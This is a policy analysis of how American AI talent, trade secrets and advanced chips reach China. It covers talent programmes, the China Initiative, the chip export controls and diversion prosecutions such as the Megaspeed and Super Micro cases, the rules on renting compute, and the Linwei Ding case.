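China's best-known scheme for bringing experts home is the Thousand Talents Program, which began in 2008. The Communist Party's Organisation Department, which manages senior appointments, oversaw it. Recruits could expect quick appointments and generous grants, and employers had to find a foreign recruit's spouse a job or pay an equivalent local salary, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Chip war*. A separate branch recruited scientists under 40. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that the programme had attracted more than 7,000 people by 2017, above its original target of 2,000.

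The Chinese government stopped promoting the programme in 2018, while American authorities were investigating scientists connected with it. About two years later, the government quietly revived it under another name, according to a Reuters investigation published in Taipei Times and based on more than 500 government documents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs the main replacement, Qiming. Recruits typically receive a signing bonus of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. The bonus is large for a university scientist, but a leading AI company can easily offer a senior researcher more.

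Qiming is one of many such schemes. CSET's *Chinese Talent Program Tracker* lists 43 national programmes and mentions more than 200 run by provinces and cities. Strider's *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that Beijing's city government has proposed a "New Thousand Talents Program" for 1,000 leading scientists, mainly from the United States and Europe, in fields that include AI. Strider thinks the programme is municipal rather than national so that it attracts less attention. The company sells security intelligence to companies and governments, so it has an interest in presenting such schemes as a threat.

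Many talent-program participants never moved to China full-time. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) says that part-time members can pass on knowledge regularly as they travel back and forth, and may set up a laboratory in China that mirrors their American one. This is a good way to transfer tacit knowledge, because a visiting professor can watch the Chinese team work and correct its mistakes. An OpenAI engineer would find this much harder, because the company would probably not allow a second job in China.

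Joining a talent programme isn't in itself a crime. A participant breaks American law if he brings an employer's trade secrets, lies about the appointment on a federal grant application or conceals the income from the tax authorities. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also requires researchers on federally funded projects to certify that they don't belong to a "malign" foreign talent programme. Broadly, that means a programme from a country of concern that requires participants to do things like hand over intellectual property or hide the contract. An engineer at a private AI company doesn't have to certify this if he has no federal grant.

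Some programmes have come close to asking for theft. DTEX's *The Persistence of China's Talent System* says some application forms asked overseas researchers for intellectual property. DTEX sells software for detecting disloyal employees, so it has a reason to emphasise such cases. An applicant could offer a patent he owns, but an engineer whose only valuable inventions belong to his employer would have an incentive to offer those.

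### Coercion

Lohn's example of forced return is Operation Fox Hunt, which China began in 2014. Officially it pursues corrupt officials and other fugitives abroad, but the FBI says China also uses it against critics and political rivals. People working for the Chinese government have followed targets in the United States and pressured their relatives in China. In 2023 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men, including a retired New York police sergeant, over a campaign to make a former Chinese city official return from New Jersey.

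That official was not a scientist, and the publicly known cases don't show China using Fox Hunt to obtain AI researchers. The same methods could work on an engineer whose parents live in China. They would be better suited to getting a file out of him than to getting him to teach, because a handler can check whether a document is genuine, but an employer can't easily tell whether an unwilling recruit is holding back his best ideas.

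### Ordinary jobs

Most people who take AI skills to China probably do so for ordinary reasons. Academics told Teng (2026, *Overseas scholars drawn to China's scientific clout, funding*) that generous budgets and rising prestige now attract researchers, especially early-career ones, whom Beijing never tried to recruit. RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, cites both American "push factors" and Chinese attractions, including money, social status and the chance to take part in China's development.

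DTEX found that Chinese companies and joint ventures also recruit engineers and executives outside the state's talent programmes, including people with no Chinese background. In 2025 ByteDance hired a senior Google researcher to lead work on its models, and Tencent appointed a former OpenAI researcher as its chief AI scientist. One experienced person in such a post can improve hundreds of decisions about what to try, and investigators could not trace most of those improvements to anything the old employer owned.

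The Chinese government also worries about know-how and talent leaving China. In early 2025, news organisations reported that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These restrictions suggest that officials now think DeepSeek's staff know things worth protecting, or fear that the staff will leave.

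### Who built DeepSeek's models

The best public data on these movements cover the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* examined the 223 people named on the company's first five major papers. It traced the careers of 201, of whom 171 were at Chinese institutions at the time and only 15 worked for American employers, according to the Hoover Institution. Forty-nine had held a research position in the United States, and 63 percent of those had stayed for just one year. Zegart and Johnston's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) reports that more than half of the researchers had never left China to study or work.

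An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) added the papers on V3.2 and V4, bringing the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 had been affiliated with an American institution. Among authors who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3 percent ended up in China.

These figures are strong evidence that China can train frontier researchers itself, but they don't show how well the United States keeps the people it trains. Most of the DeepSeek authors live in China, but that is a poor guide to how many emigrants return, because someone who moved to the United States and stayed is unlikely to appear on a DeepSeek paper. Lohn says that the United States has a good record of keeping foreign talent, and nothing in the DeepSeek data contradicts him. The study also found that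 authors who had spent longer in America were no less likely to return, but only 13 of them had spent five years or more there.

Experience abroad seems to be more common among DeepSeek's most important staff. The study identifies a "key team" of 31 people who worked on all seven papers. Ten of them had made their whole careers in China, so up to 21, or about two-thirds, had been affiliated with an institution elsewhere, compared with 46 percent of all authors with known careers. The difference may exist because time abroad made them better researchers, or because foreign universities accept the students who are already the best.

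Almost none of this is evidence about stolen secrets. A year at an American university can teach someone how to run experiments and whom to ask for advice, but it doesn't give them access to OpenAI's private training recipe. The study would be more useful on this question if it separated people who had worked at a frontier developer from people who had only studied or taught at a university.

### The China Initiative

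The China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022, was the American government's largest attempt to stop people from carrying technology to China. It aimed to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft for China's benefit. The department also told prosecutors to look for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers and others who gather technology without being professional spies. Many of the best-known cases involved university scientists, who were often charged with hiding a Chinese appointment or grant rather than with stealing anything.

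These university cases had mixed results. In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, after his trial ended without a verdict. In December 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of tax offences and of lying about his involvement in the Thousand Talents Program. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The initiative also included much stronger cases, such as that of the intelligence officer Xu Yanjun.

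By December 2021, MIT Technology Review had counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted about a quarter. Civil-rights groups and many scientists said the Justice Department was singling people out for their ethnicity. Defenders of the initiative replied that China concentrates its recruitment on people with Chinese backgrounds, so even fair prosecutors would charge mostly them. On the conviction rate, defenders could point out that many of the accused were in China, where American courts can't try them.

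The defenders' point about recruitment is reasonable for theft and espionage. It is weaker for undisclosed appointments, because American scientists also hold posts in countries such as Germany and Israel. A fair test would compare how prosecutors treated scientists who failed to report posts in different countries. Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general who ended the initiative, said he had found no evidence of prejudice in the decisions to prosecute. But he thought that grouping the cases under a program named after China had given the impression that the department used a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to that country.

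Critics also say that the initiative drove away scientists who took their skills to China. A count of departures after 2018 can't show whether they are right, because the pandemic, visa restrictions and rising Chinese salaries could also have led scientists to leave. Comparing Chinese-born researchers with Indian-born ones in the same fields, before and after 2018, would control for some of these other causes. If the critics are right, the initiative may have sent more tacit knowledge to China than it kept in the United States, because scientists who leave take all their experience with them.

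The initiative ended nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its university cases reveal very little about how the private methods of today's AI companies spread. Prosecutors still bring trade-secret cases without the initiative, as the charges against Ding showed.

### Telling theft from movement

The timing of technical changes would help show how American know-how reaches China. If a Chinese company starts using an American developer's secret training method soon after hiring one of that developer's engineers, the engineer is the most likely source. If the method appears after a break-in and the company has hired nobody who knew it, theft is more likely. If several Chinese companies adopt it at about the same time, they may all have read the same paper or developed the method independently.

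Details that serve no purpose would be stronger evidence. Programmers often make arbitrary choices, such as the name of a setting or the order of two interchangeable steps, and they leave harmless mistakes in their code. Someone who remembers a method will usually write new code with different quirks. A Chinese program that repeated an American company's private mistakes would almost certainly contain copied files. Investigators would need to see the Chinese code, which is easiest when the Chinese company publishes it or an American court orders the company to hand it over.

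Researchers could also compare Chinese companies over time. DeepSeek has relied mainly on people who trained in China, while ByteDance and Tencent have put former employees of American developers in senior posts. If companies that hire such people then improve faster than similar companies that don't, the recruits probably bring a lot of know-how with them. The comparison would have to control for computing power, because companies that can afford these recruits also tend to have more chips.

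American developers hold the most useful records for studying theft. They know which employees left for Chinese companies and can check what those people copied in their last months, and they know about undisclosed break-ins. A trusted outside body could collect these records from several developers and publish totals without naming anyone. The public mainly hears about cases that reach a court or a newspaper, and an engineer who copies files is much more likely to become one of those cases than one who remembers what he learned.

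## How much American computing power reaches Chinese developers?

Chinese developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and the best ones are American designs. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Chinese developers have obtained some anyway, but smuggling is secret, so the number is uncertain. A widely cited estimate of the chips smuggled in 2024 ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Developers also rent chips located outside China, which some estimates of China's computing power leave out.

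### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the controls on 7 October 2022. According to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), they covered advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. They also covered chipmaking equipment, because the aim was to stop China from both buying advanced chips and making its own. The rules apply to Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over foreign products that depend on American technology. The National Law Review notes that a chip stays under the rules after a foreign company builds it into a server.

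BIS classifies chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

A data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its TPP per square millimetre is at least 5.92. BIS added this density test in October 2023 to replace a limit on how fast chips exchange data, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia had met the earlier limit with the H800, which computes as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The H20 fell below both new thresholds, with a TPP of 2,368 spread over a large chip,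 so the US government had to restrict it separately in April 2025.

The 2023 rules also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, to stop traders from shipping chips to China through them. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor, to the controls, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Chinese chipmakers had been buying this memory abroad because they could not make enough of it.

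### Three routes, and the law on each

Diversion happens when a company outside China orders servers, says it will use them itself, and then sends them to China. This is a crime under American law for anyone involved who knows where the chips are going, but it may not be a crime in the country where the company is based. Singapore, for example, says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export restrictions, but will act against companies that use fraud to get around them.

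A developer can also rent chips in a foreign data centre. This was apparently lawful until November 2026, although BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited it.

The slowest route is to learn to make equivalent chips. Chinese companies can legally hire foreign engineers and study published research, but stealing a manufacturer's secrets is a crime. Since 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. A Chinese company can save time by designing a chip and paying a foreign factory to make it, but American rules restrict this too.

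### Prosecutions for diversion

The strongest public evidence of diversion is a guilty plea from October 2025, in which a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner admitted to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips.

The Justice Department alleged a far larger scheme in March 2026, in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology to China*. The defendants were a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Prosecutors say the three arranged for a company in South-East Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The defendants allegedly displayed thousands of dummy servers to satisfy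 inspectors. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which said that it was cooperating and that the alleged conduct broke its rules.

Many reports quote only the $2.5 billion, which is the value of what the South-East Asian company bought. Prosecutors traced $510 million of that to China in that period. Both figures are allegations, and if the indictment is accurate, the amount diverted could lie anywhere between them.

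Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over about $390 million of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. In autumn 2026 American authorities arrested a Californian accused of smuggling more than $300 million of Nvidia chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. The Justice and Commerce departments say they have charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

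| Case | Amount | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Super Micro co-founder and two others | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly traced to China | Indictment, March 2026 |
| Three men in Singapore | About $390 million | Fraud charges, February 2025 |
| Californian exporter | More than $300 million | Arrest, autumn 2026 |
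| Megaspeed | At least $4.8 billion bought, about $2 billion allegedly moved to China | Criminal investigation, no public charges by 1 December 2026 |

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Until 2023 it was called 7Road International, after the Chinese gaming company it came from, according to Barik of The Indian Express. Nvidia says Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders. Trade records cited by The New York Times show that a Malaysian affiliate bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026.

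In late 2024 an American official visited one of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres and reportedly found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. Unused chips earn no revenue, so the official had reason to suspect that they were going somewhere else. But a data centre waiting for electricity or cooling equipment would also have chips in boxes.

The inquiry continued for two years. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said in a joint statement on 17 November 2026 that investigators had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month, and American agents inspected a Megaspeed site with Singaporean police. Yet large shipments of Nvidia chips reportedly kept reaching the Malaysian affiliate for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

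Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times account of the case. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the Commerce agents and said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had permitted the contact. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler had instructed the agents to keep handling the case strictly according to the rules. Some officials nonetheless feared that the contact could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work and now leads a criminal investigation.

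A press investigation in October 2025 claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China, which would be diversion. Other reports say that it supplied Alibaba with computing power from chips that stayed in South-East Asia, which was apparently lawful at the time. Chips that stayed there weren't smuggled into China, so adding all $4.8 billion to the smuggling total would overstate it.

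In May 2026 Culper Research, an investment firm, alleged that Alibaba had financed Megaspeed's purchases. It pointed to $2.9 billion in refundable deposits from an undisclosed source, which helped increase Megaspeed's balance sheet from $33 million to $3 billion in a year. Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, had also pledged its business as collateral to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Culper had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, so it stood to profit from the accusation. The corporate filings it cites are more persuasive than its conclusions, since a large tenant might finance a data centre without moving any chips to China.

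On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other South-East Asian companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which controlled exports need a special licence. BIS will normally refuse licences for these companies. The stated reason was a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. A company can therefore be listed without having diverted anything. The listing document did not say which products were involved or who might receive them.

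Alibaba called the listing erroneous and told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that Apex had never diverted restricted chips. MSFusion, another listed company, had already denied any shareholding links with Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it takes American export law "extremely seriously", and has hired a US law firm to check its compliance.

Critics also questioned whether the listing was strict enough. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that it omits the usual note extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain American technology, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS replied that supplying any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever it was made.

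### The intelligence allegation

In autumn 2026 The New York Times reported that a former Megaspeed executive had been in contact with China's Ministry of State Security for more than a year. Unnamed American officials believed she was passing information to Beijing. Other reports suggested the ministry had recruited her to gather information about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom she knew, and perhaps to influence his position on chip exports.

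The allegation remains unproven. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy, and that the FBI was investigating the reports. Singapore said its investigation of Megaspeed did not concern her alleged intelligence links. Nvidia's board appointed independent directors to investigate, but said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security. China's foreign ministry called the claim "purely unsubstantiated" and an attempt to smear China.

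Huang testified under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, in a closed session with leaders of two House committees. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports Representative Gregory Meeks's account of the testimony. Meeks said Huang had left his phone and other devices in a room with the former executive, but had "no reason to believe" that she took anything. According to Meeks, Huang also acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules, though he did not specifically say that they were Nvidia's. Huang had previously denied that such diversion was happening.

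Two days later Huang testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee. He said he had never given the former executive sensitive or confidential information, had not believed she was a spy, and had received no warning about her from the government, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, which does not rule out diversion by customers it did not suspect.

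No public evidence shows that the former executive obtained chip technology or changed Huang's mind. Nvidia's commercial interest in a very large market is enough to explain his lobbying for exports. If she did work for the ministry, the case would resemble Xu Yanjun's attempts to recruit aviation employees more than smuggling, and it would not show how many chips Megaspeed sent to China.

### From dollars to chips

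Reports of smuggling usually give a value in dollars. To turn it into chips, one has to know what kind they were and what someone paid. In autumn 2025 a server with eight H200s sold for roughly $300,000 in mainland China. If Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate had spent its $4.8 billion only on such servers at that price, it would have received

$4.8 billion ÷ $300,000 = 16,000 servers, or 128,000 chips.

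Some of the equipment reportedly used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. At an assumed $3 million for a rack of 72, the same money would buy 1,600 racks, or about 115,000 chips. That is fewer chips but about twice the computing power, equal to about 262,000 H200s, because each Blackwell chip has a TPP of 36,000, compared with 15,832 for the H200.

The price also depends on where in the supply chain the chips are sold. By October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 in China, so $4.8 billion would buy only about 43,000 chips. A rise in the value of smuggled goods may therefore mean that smuggling has become harder and the chips scarcer.

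### What the estimates say

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It relied largely on press reports and traders' accounts of individual deals. These can show that smuggling occurs and give a rough lower limit, but estimating the number of chips in undiscovered deals takes a lot of guesswork, which explains much of the range.

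Epoch AI's later estimate covers several years and measures computing power. It combined evidence of chips diverted from legal sales with evidence from the resale market inside China. Its central figure was about 660,000 "H100 equivalents" by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip with twice the H100's computing power counts as two, so the number of physical chips would be lower if many were Blackwells.

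The two estimates are closer than they look. If smugglers had brought in 140,000 H100-class chips in each of 2024 and 2025, the total would be 280,000, just below the bottom of Epoch's range. If they had switched to the more powerful Blackwell chips in 2025, the total in H100 equivalents would be well within that range.

In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts and company filings that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It found servers with eight B200s, a type of Blackwell chip, selling for about $490,000. If all the money was spent on those servers, it bought about 16,000 chips, with the computing power of 37,000 H100s. A full year at that rate would bring in nearly 150,000 H100 equivalents, and the newspaper presumably didn't find every deal.

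Court cases account for much less than Epoch's central estimate. If every dollar in the cases above had been spent on diverted chips, the total would be about $5.4 billion, including $2.5 billion for the Super Micro case and the disputed $2 billion for Megaspeed. At $300,000 a server, that would buy about 143,000 chips. If Epoch is right, either most of the smuggling has never appeared in a public case or a large share of the chips were Blackwells.

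Comparing smuggled chips with other sources of computing power requires a common measure, such as total processing performance (TPP). An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's TPP, and Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 81 percent.

| Source of chips | Estimated number | Roughly equal to this many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| H20s that Nvidia sold legally in 2024 | About 1 million | 150,000 |
| Smuggled chips in 2024 (CNAS) | 140,000, but anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 140,000 if all were H100s or H200s |
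| Huawei's advanced chips in 2025 (Kessler) | About 200,000 | 160,000 if all were 910Cs |
| H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August 2026 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Smuggled chips up to the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Not directly comparable | 660,000, but anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million |

By CNAS's median estimate, chips smuggled in 2024 gave Chinese users about as much raw computing power as all of Nvidia's legal H20 sales that year. The table understates how well the H20 runs finished models, because speed there depends heavily on memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Smuggled chips are therefore most important for training. But they are harder to use in very large groups, because a developer that buys through many small traders gets them a few servers at a time and can't get support from Nvidia when they break.

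### Renting instead of smuggling

Smuggling chips has little advantage over renting them if renting is legal. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was one of the top customers of Oracle's and Google's cloud services, and that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so three gigawatts could power 300,000 such servers, with 2.4 million chips, before allowing for cooling. The real number must be far smaller, because the data centres also do ordinary computing and serve other customers, and some were still under construction. But if even a quarter of that capacity powered AI chips for Chinese customers, the number of chips would match Epoch's central estimate for smuggling.

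American policy on these rentals was ambiguous. In May 2025 BIS warned that training AI models for Chinese companies in foreign data centres was a "red flag" for possible military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The warning suggests that BIS did not think such rentals were already forbidden.

The rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to rent Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 750 H100s. Four racks of Nvidia's newest Blackwells exceed that limit. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit just by spreading chips across several buildings.

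This threshold is low compared with the clusters that train frontier models, but it still allows useful work. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800s, which compute as fast as H100s. At 750 chips running all day, that comes to

2,788,000 ÷ (750 × 24) = 155 days.

A Chinese developer could therefore repeat the V3 run in about five months without exceeding the threshold, but within those limits it could not train a model of the latest size or run the many experiments that come before a final training run.

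Companies that sell the hardware must do much of the enforcement. A supplier must find out whether Chinese companies own or control a data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to say, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The rule also covers an operator that trains a model itself and passes it to a Chinese customer, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Otherwise a Chinese developer could send an operator its data and receive the trained weights without using the chips itself.

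Another part of the rule targets diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user has an American headquarters or parent and the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule imposes a similar requirement on the United Arab Emirates.

The rule doesn't cover computing power used exclusively to recommend products or content, which should help companies such as ByteDance that run large video services. It also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them haven't been exported. A Chinese company could in principle still rent from an American cloud provider in Texas, where the American government could more easily see what the company was doing.

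Operators that already exceed the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to VOA. BIS will judge each application separately, so the rule's effect will depend on how many it approves. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the rule could delay the next flagship models from Moonshot and Z.AI. The rule could face a legal challenge, since it regulates a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies using chips they already own. WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority.

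### Learning to make the chips

The best AI chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography or expensive workarounds. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with ASML's older machines by printing each layer several times, but the extra steps raise costs and ruin more chips.

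In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Some recruits received signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan and worked under false names. The machine could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Hiring these engineers was not a crime, though those who brought ASML's confidential documents or designs with them may have broken the law. Experienced engineers are not enough without specialised parts, such as the mirrors that focus the light.

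Foreign factories were a quicker source of chips. In 2024 researchers found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, in a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, and an intermediary had apparently placed the orders. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Huawei's 910C processor uses two, so that would be enough for a million processors. Their computing power would equal that of about 810,000 H100s, more than Epoch's central estimate for smuggling. Huawei probably could not finish all the processors, since some dies fail and each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory.

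Under the November rule, a factory has fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is exempt if the chip's designer is in China or has a Chinese parent company, according to the National Law Review.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Huang argues that selling weaker American chips to China would slow its domestic chip industry, because Chinese developers would write their software for Nvidia's hardware and Huawei would lose customers and the money to improve its products. He argues that controls speed that industry up by leaving Chinese companies no choice but to buy from Huawei. Ma Jihua, a Chinese industry analyst, likewise told Global Times that the restrictions could accelerate investment in Chinese chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed since the H20 ban.

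Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2022, and that Beijing turned away American chips when Washington offered them. They also argue that Huawei's main problem is making enough chips, and that its output of about 200,000 in 2025 could hardly have met Chinese demand. On this view, an H200 sold to Alibaba adds to China's computing power today and takes little business from Huawei, which would have sold its whole output anyway.

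The reply is stronger while Huawei can't make enough chips. If Chinese factories solve that problem, Huawei will need customers and mature software, and Huang's argument will carry more weight. Kyle Chan expects both effects, first a wider gap between American and Chinese models and later less Chinese dependence on foreign suppliers. Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. The equipment controls matter to both sides of this dispute because they limit how quickly Huawei can increase production, regardless of Nvidia's sales.

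### How to measure the scale

Investigators could settle the Megaspeed question by matching the serial numbers of the chips it bought to those in its data centres. They would need to read the numbers from working machines, since the Super Micro indictment suggests that counting servers on shelves isn't enough.

A cheaper way to check where the chips are is to compare a data centre's power use with what its equipment should draw. The 16,000 H200 servers in the example above would draw about 160 megawatts at full load, and the 1,600 Blackwell racks about 210. If Megaspeed's data centres had never used more than 50 megawatts, most of the equipment was either idle or somewhere else. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Someone could use those disclosures to make the same comparison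 for the whole country.

Nvidia could also help. Huang told the Senate that the company had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to detect smuggling. A chip that regularly reported its location would be hard to move unnoticed, but a smuggler can keep it off the internet, and Nvidia would then know only that it had stopped reporting. If Nvidia published how many chips were sold, located and missing in each country, the estimates would still narrow considerably.

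The licence applications due by 17 February 2027 should give BIS its first systematic count of large overseas data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. The count will miss operators that ignore the rule, and BIS may keep the results confidential. Even a published total without company names would show whether renting has supplied more computing power than smuggling.

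## Is the Chinese state behind it?

People call a case "state-backed" when an intelligence officer tells an engineer which files to copy, and also when an engineer copies files on his own and hopes that a city government will buy what he builds. The Chinese government runs the operation in the first case but may not know about the second. Separating five degrees of state involvement makes cases easier to compare.

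### Five degrees of involvement

| What the state does | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the acquisition | An official's instructions, given beforehand | An intrusion that investigators traced to China |
| Pays for it | A contract or salary for obtaining the technology | A state fund's investment in the company's other work |
| Rewards it afterwards | A purchase, grant or post from officials who knew where the technology came from | A grant from officials who didn't know |
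| Knows and tolerates it | Proof that officials knew in time, could have stopped it and chose not to | Officials learning of it from the news after it ended |
| Merely benefits | A state body using the technology | A national plan that names the technology as a priority |

Xu Yanjun's attempt to steal GE's trade secrets belongs in the top row because Xu, a Ministry of State Security officer, asked for the documents himself. Many claims of state involvement rest on the evidence in the right-hand column because it is much easier to find.

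A court's verdict doesn't settle where a case belongs in the table, because the crime of economic espionage depends on what the thief intended or knew. An engineer who sells a stolen chip design to a company without knowing that the MSS runs it has probably committed only trade-secret theft, even though the state paid for the theft.

### What Linwei Ding took

The prosecution of Linwei Ding is the fullest test so far of whether the Chinese state was behind an AI case. Ding moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019, where he wrote software that helped AI chips run efficiently in the company's supercomputing data centres.

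Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors also gave a larger total of 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets, so the smaller page count may cover only those.

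The secrets covered Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), its systems built from other companies' chips, and a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. They also covered the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. All of this concerns how to build the machine that trains a model, so it would not have given anyone Google's models or its training recipes.

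About three weeks after the copying began, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer. The salary was 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). Ding spent five months in China that winter and joined meetings with Rongshu's potential investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

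That November he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing at an event run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese firm that trains and funds start-ups. A few days later he circulated a company document that referred to Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In December he prepared an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

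Google noticed in early December that Ding had uploaded more files while he was in China. According to the indictment, he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, then booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024 and resigned. Less than two weeks before resigning, he had downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer. Around 29 December Google learned of the Beijing presentation, checked his earlier activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

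### From theft to economic espionage

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024. In February 2025 prosecutors obtained a new indictment with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for each category of secrets. As evidence of a link to the Chinese government, they used the talent application, a presentation that cited national AI policies, and an internal memo about selling services to government agencies and public universities. They also said he meant to help two state-controlled organisations build an AI supercomputer and develop chips.

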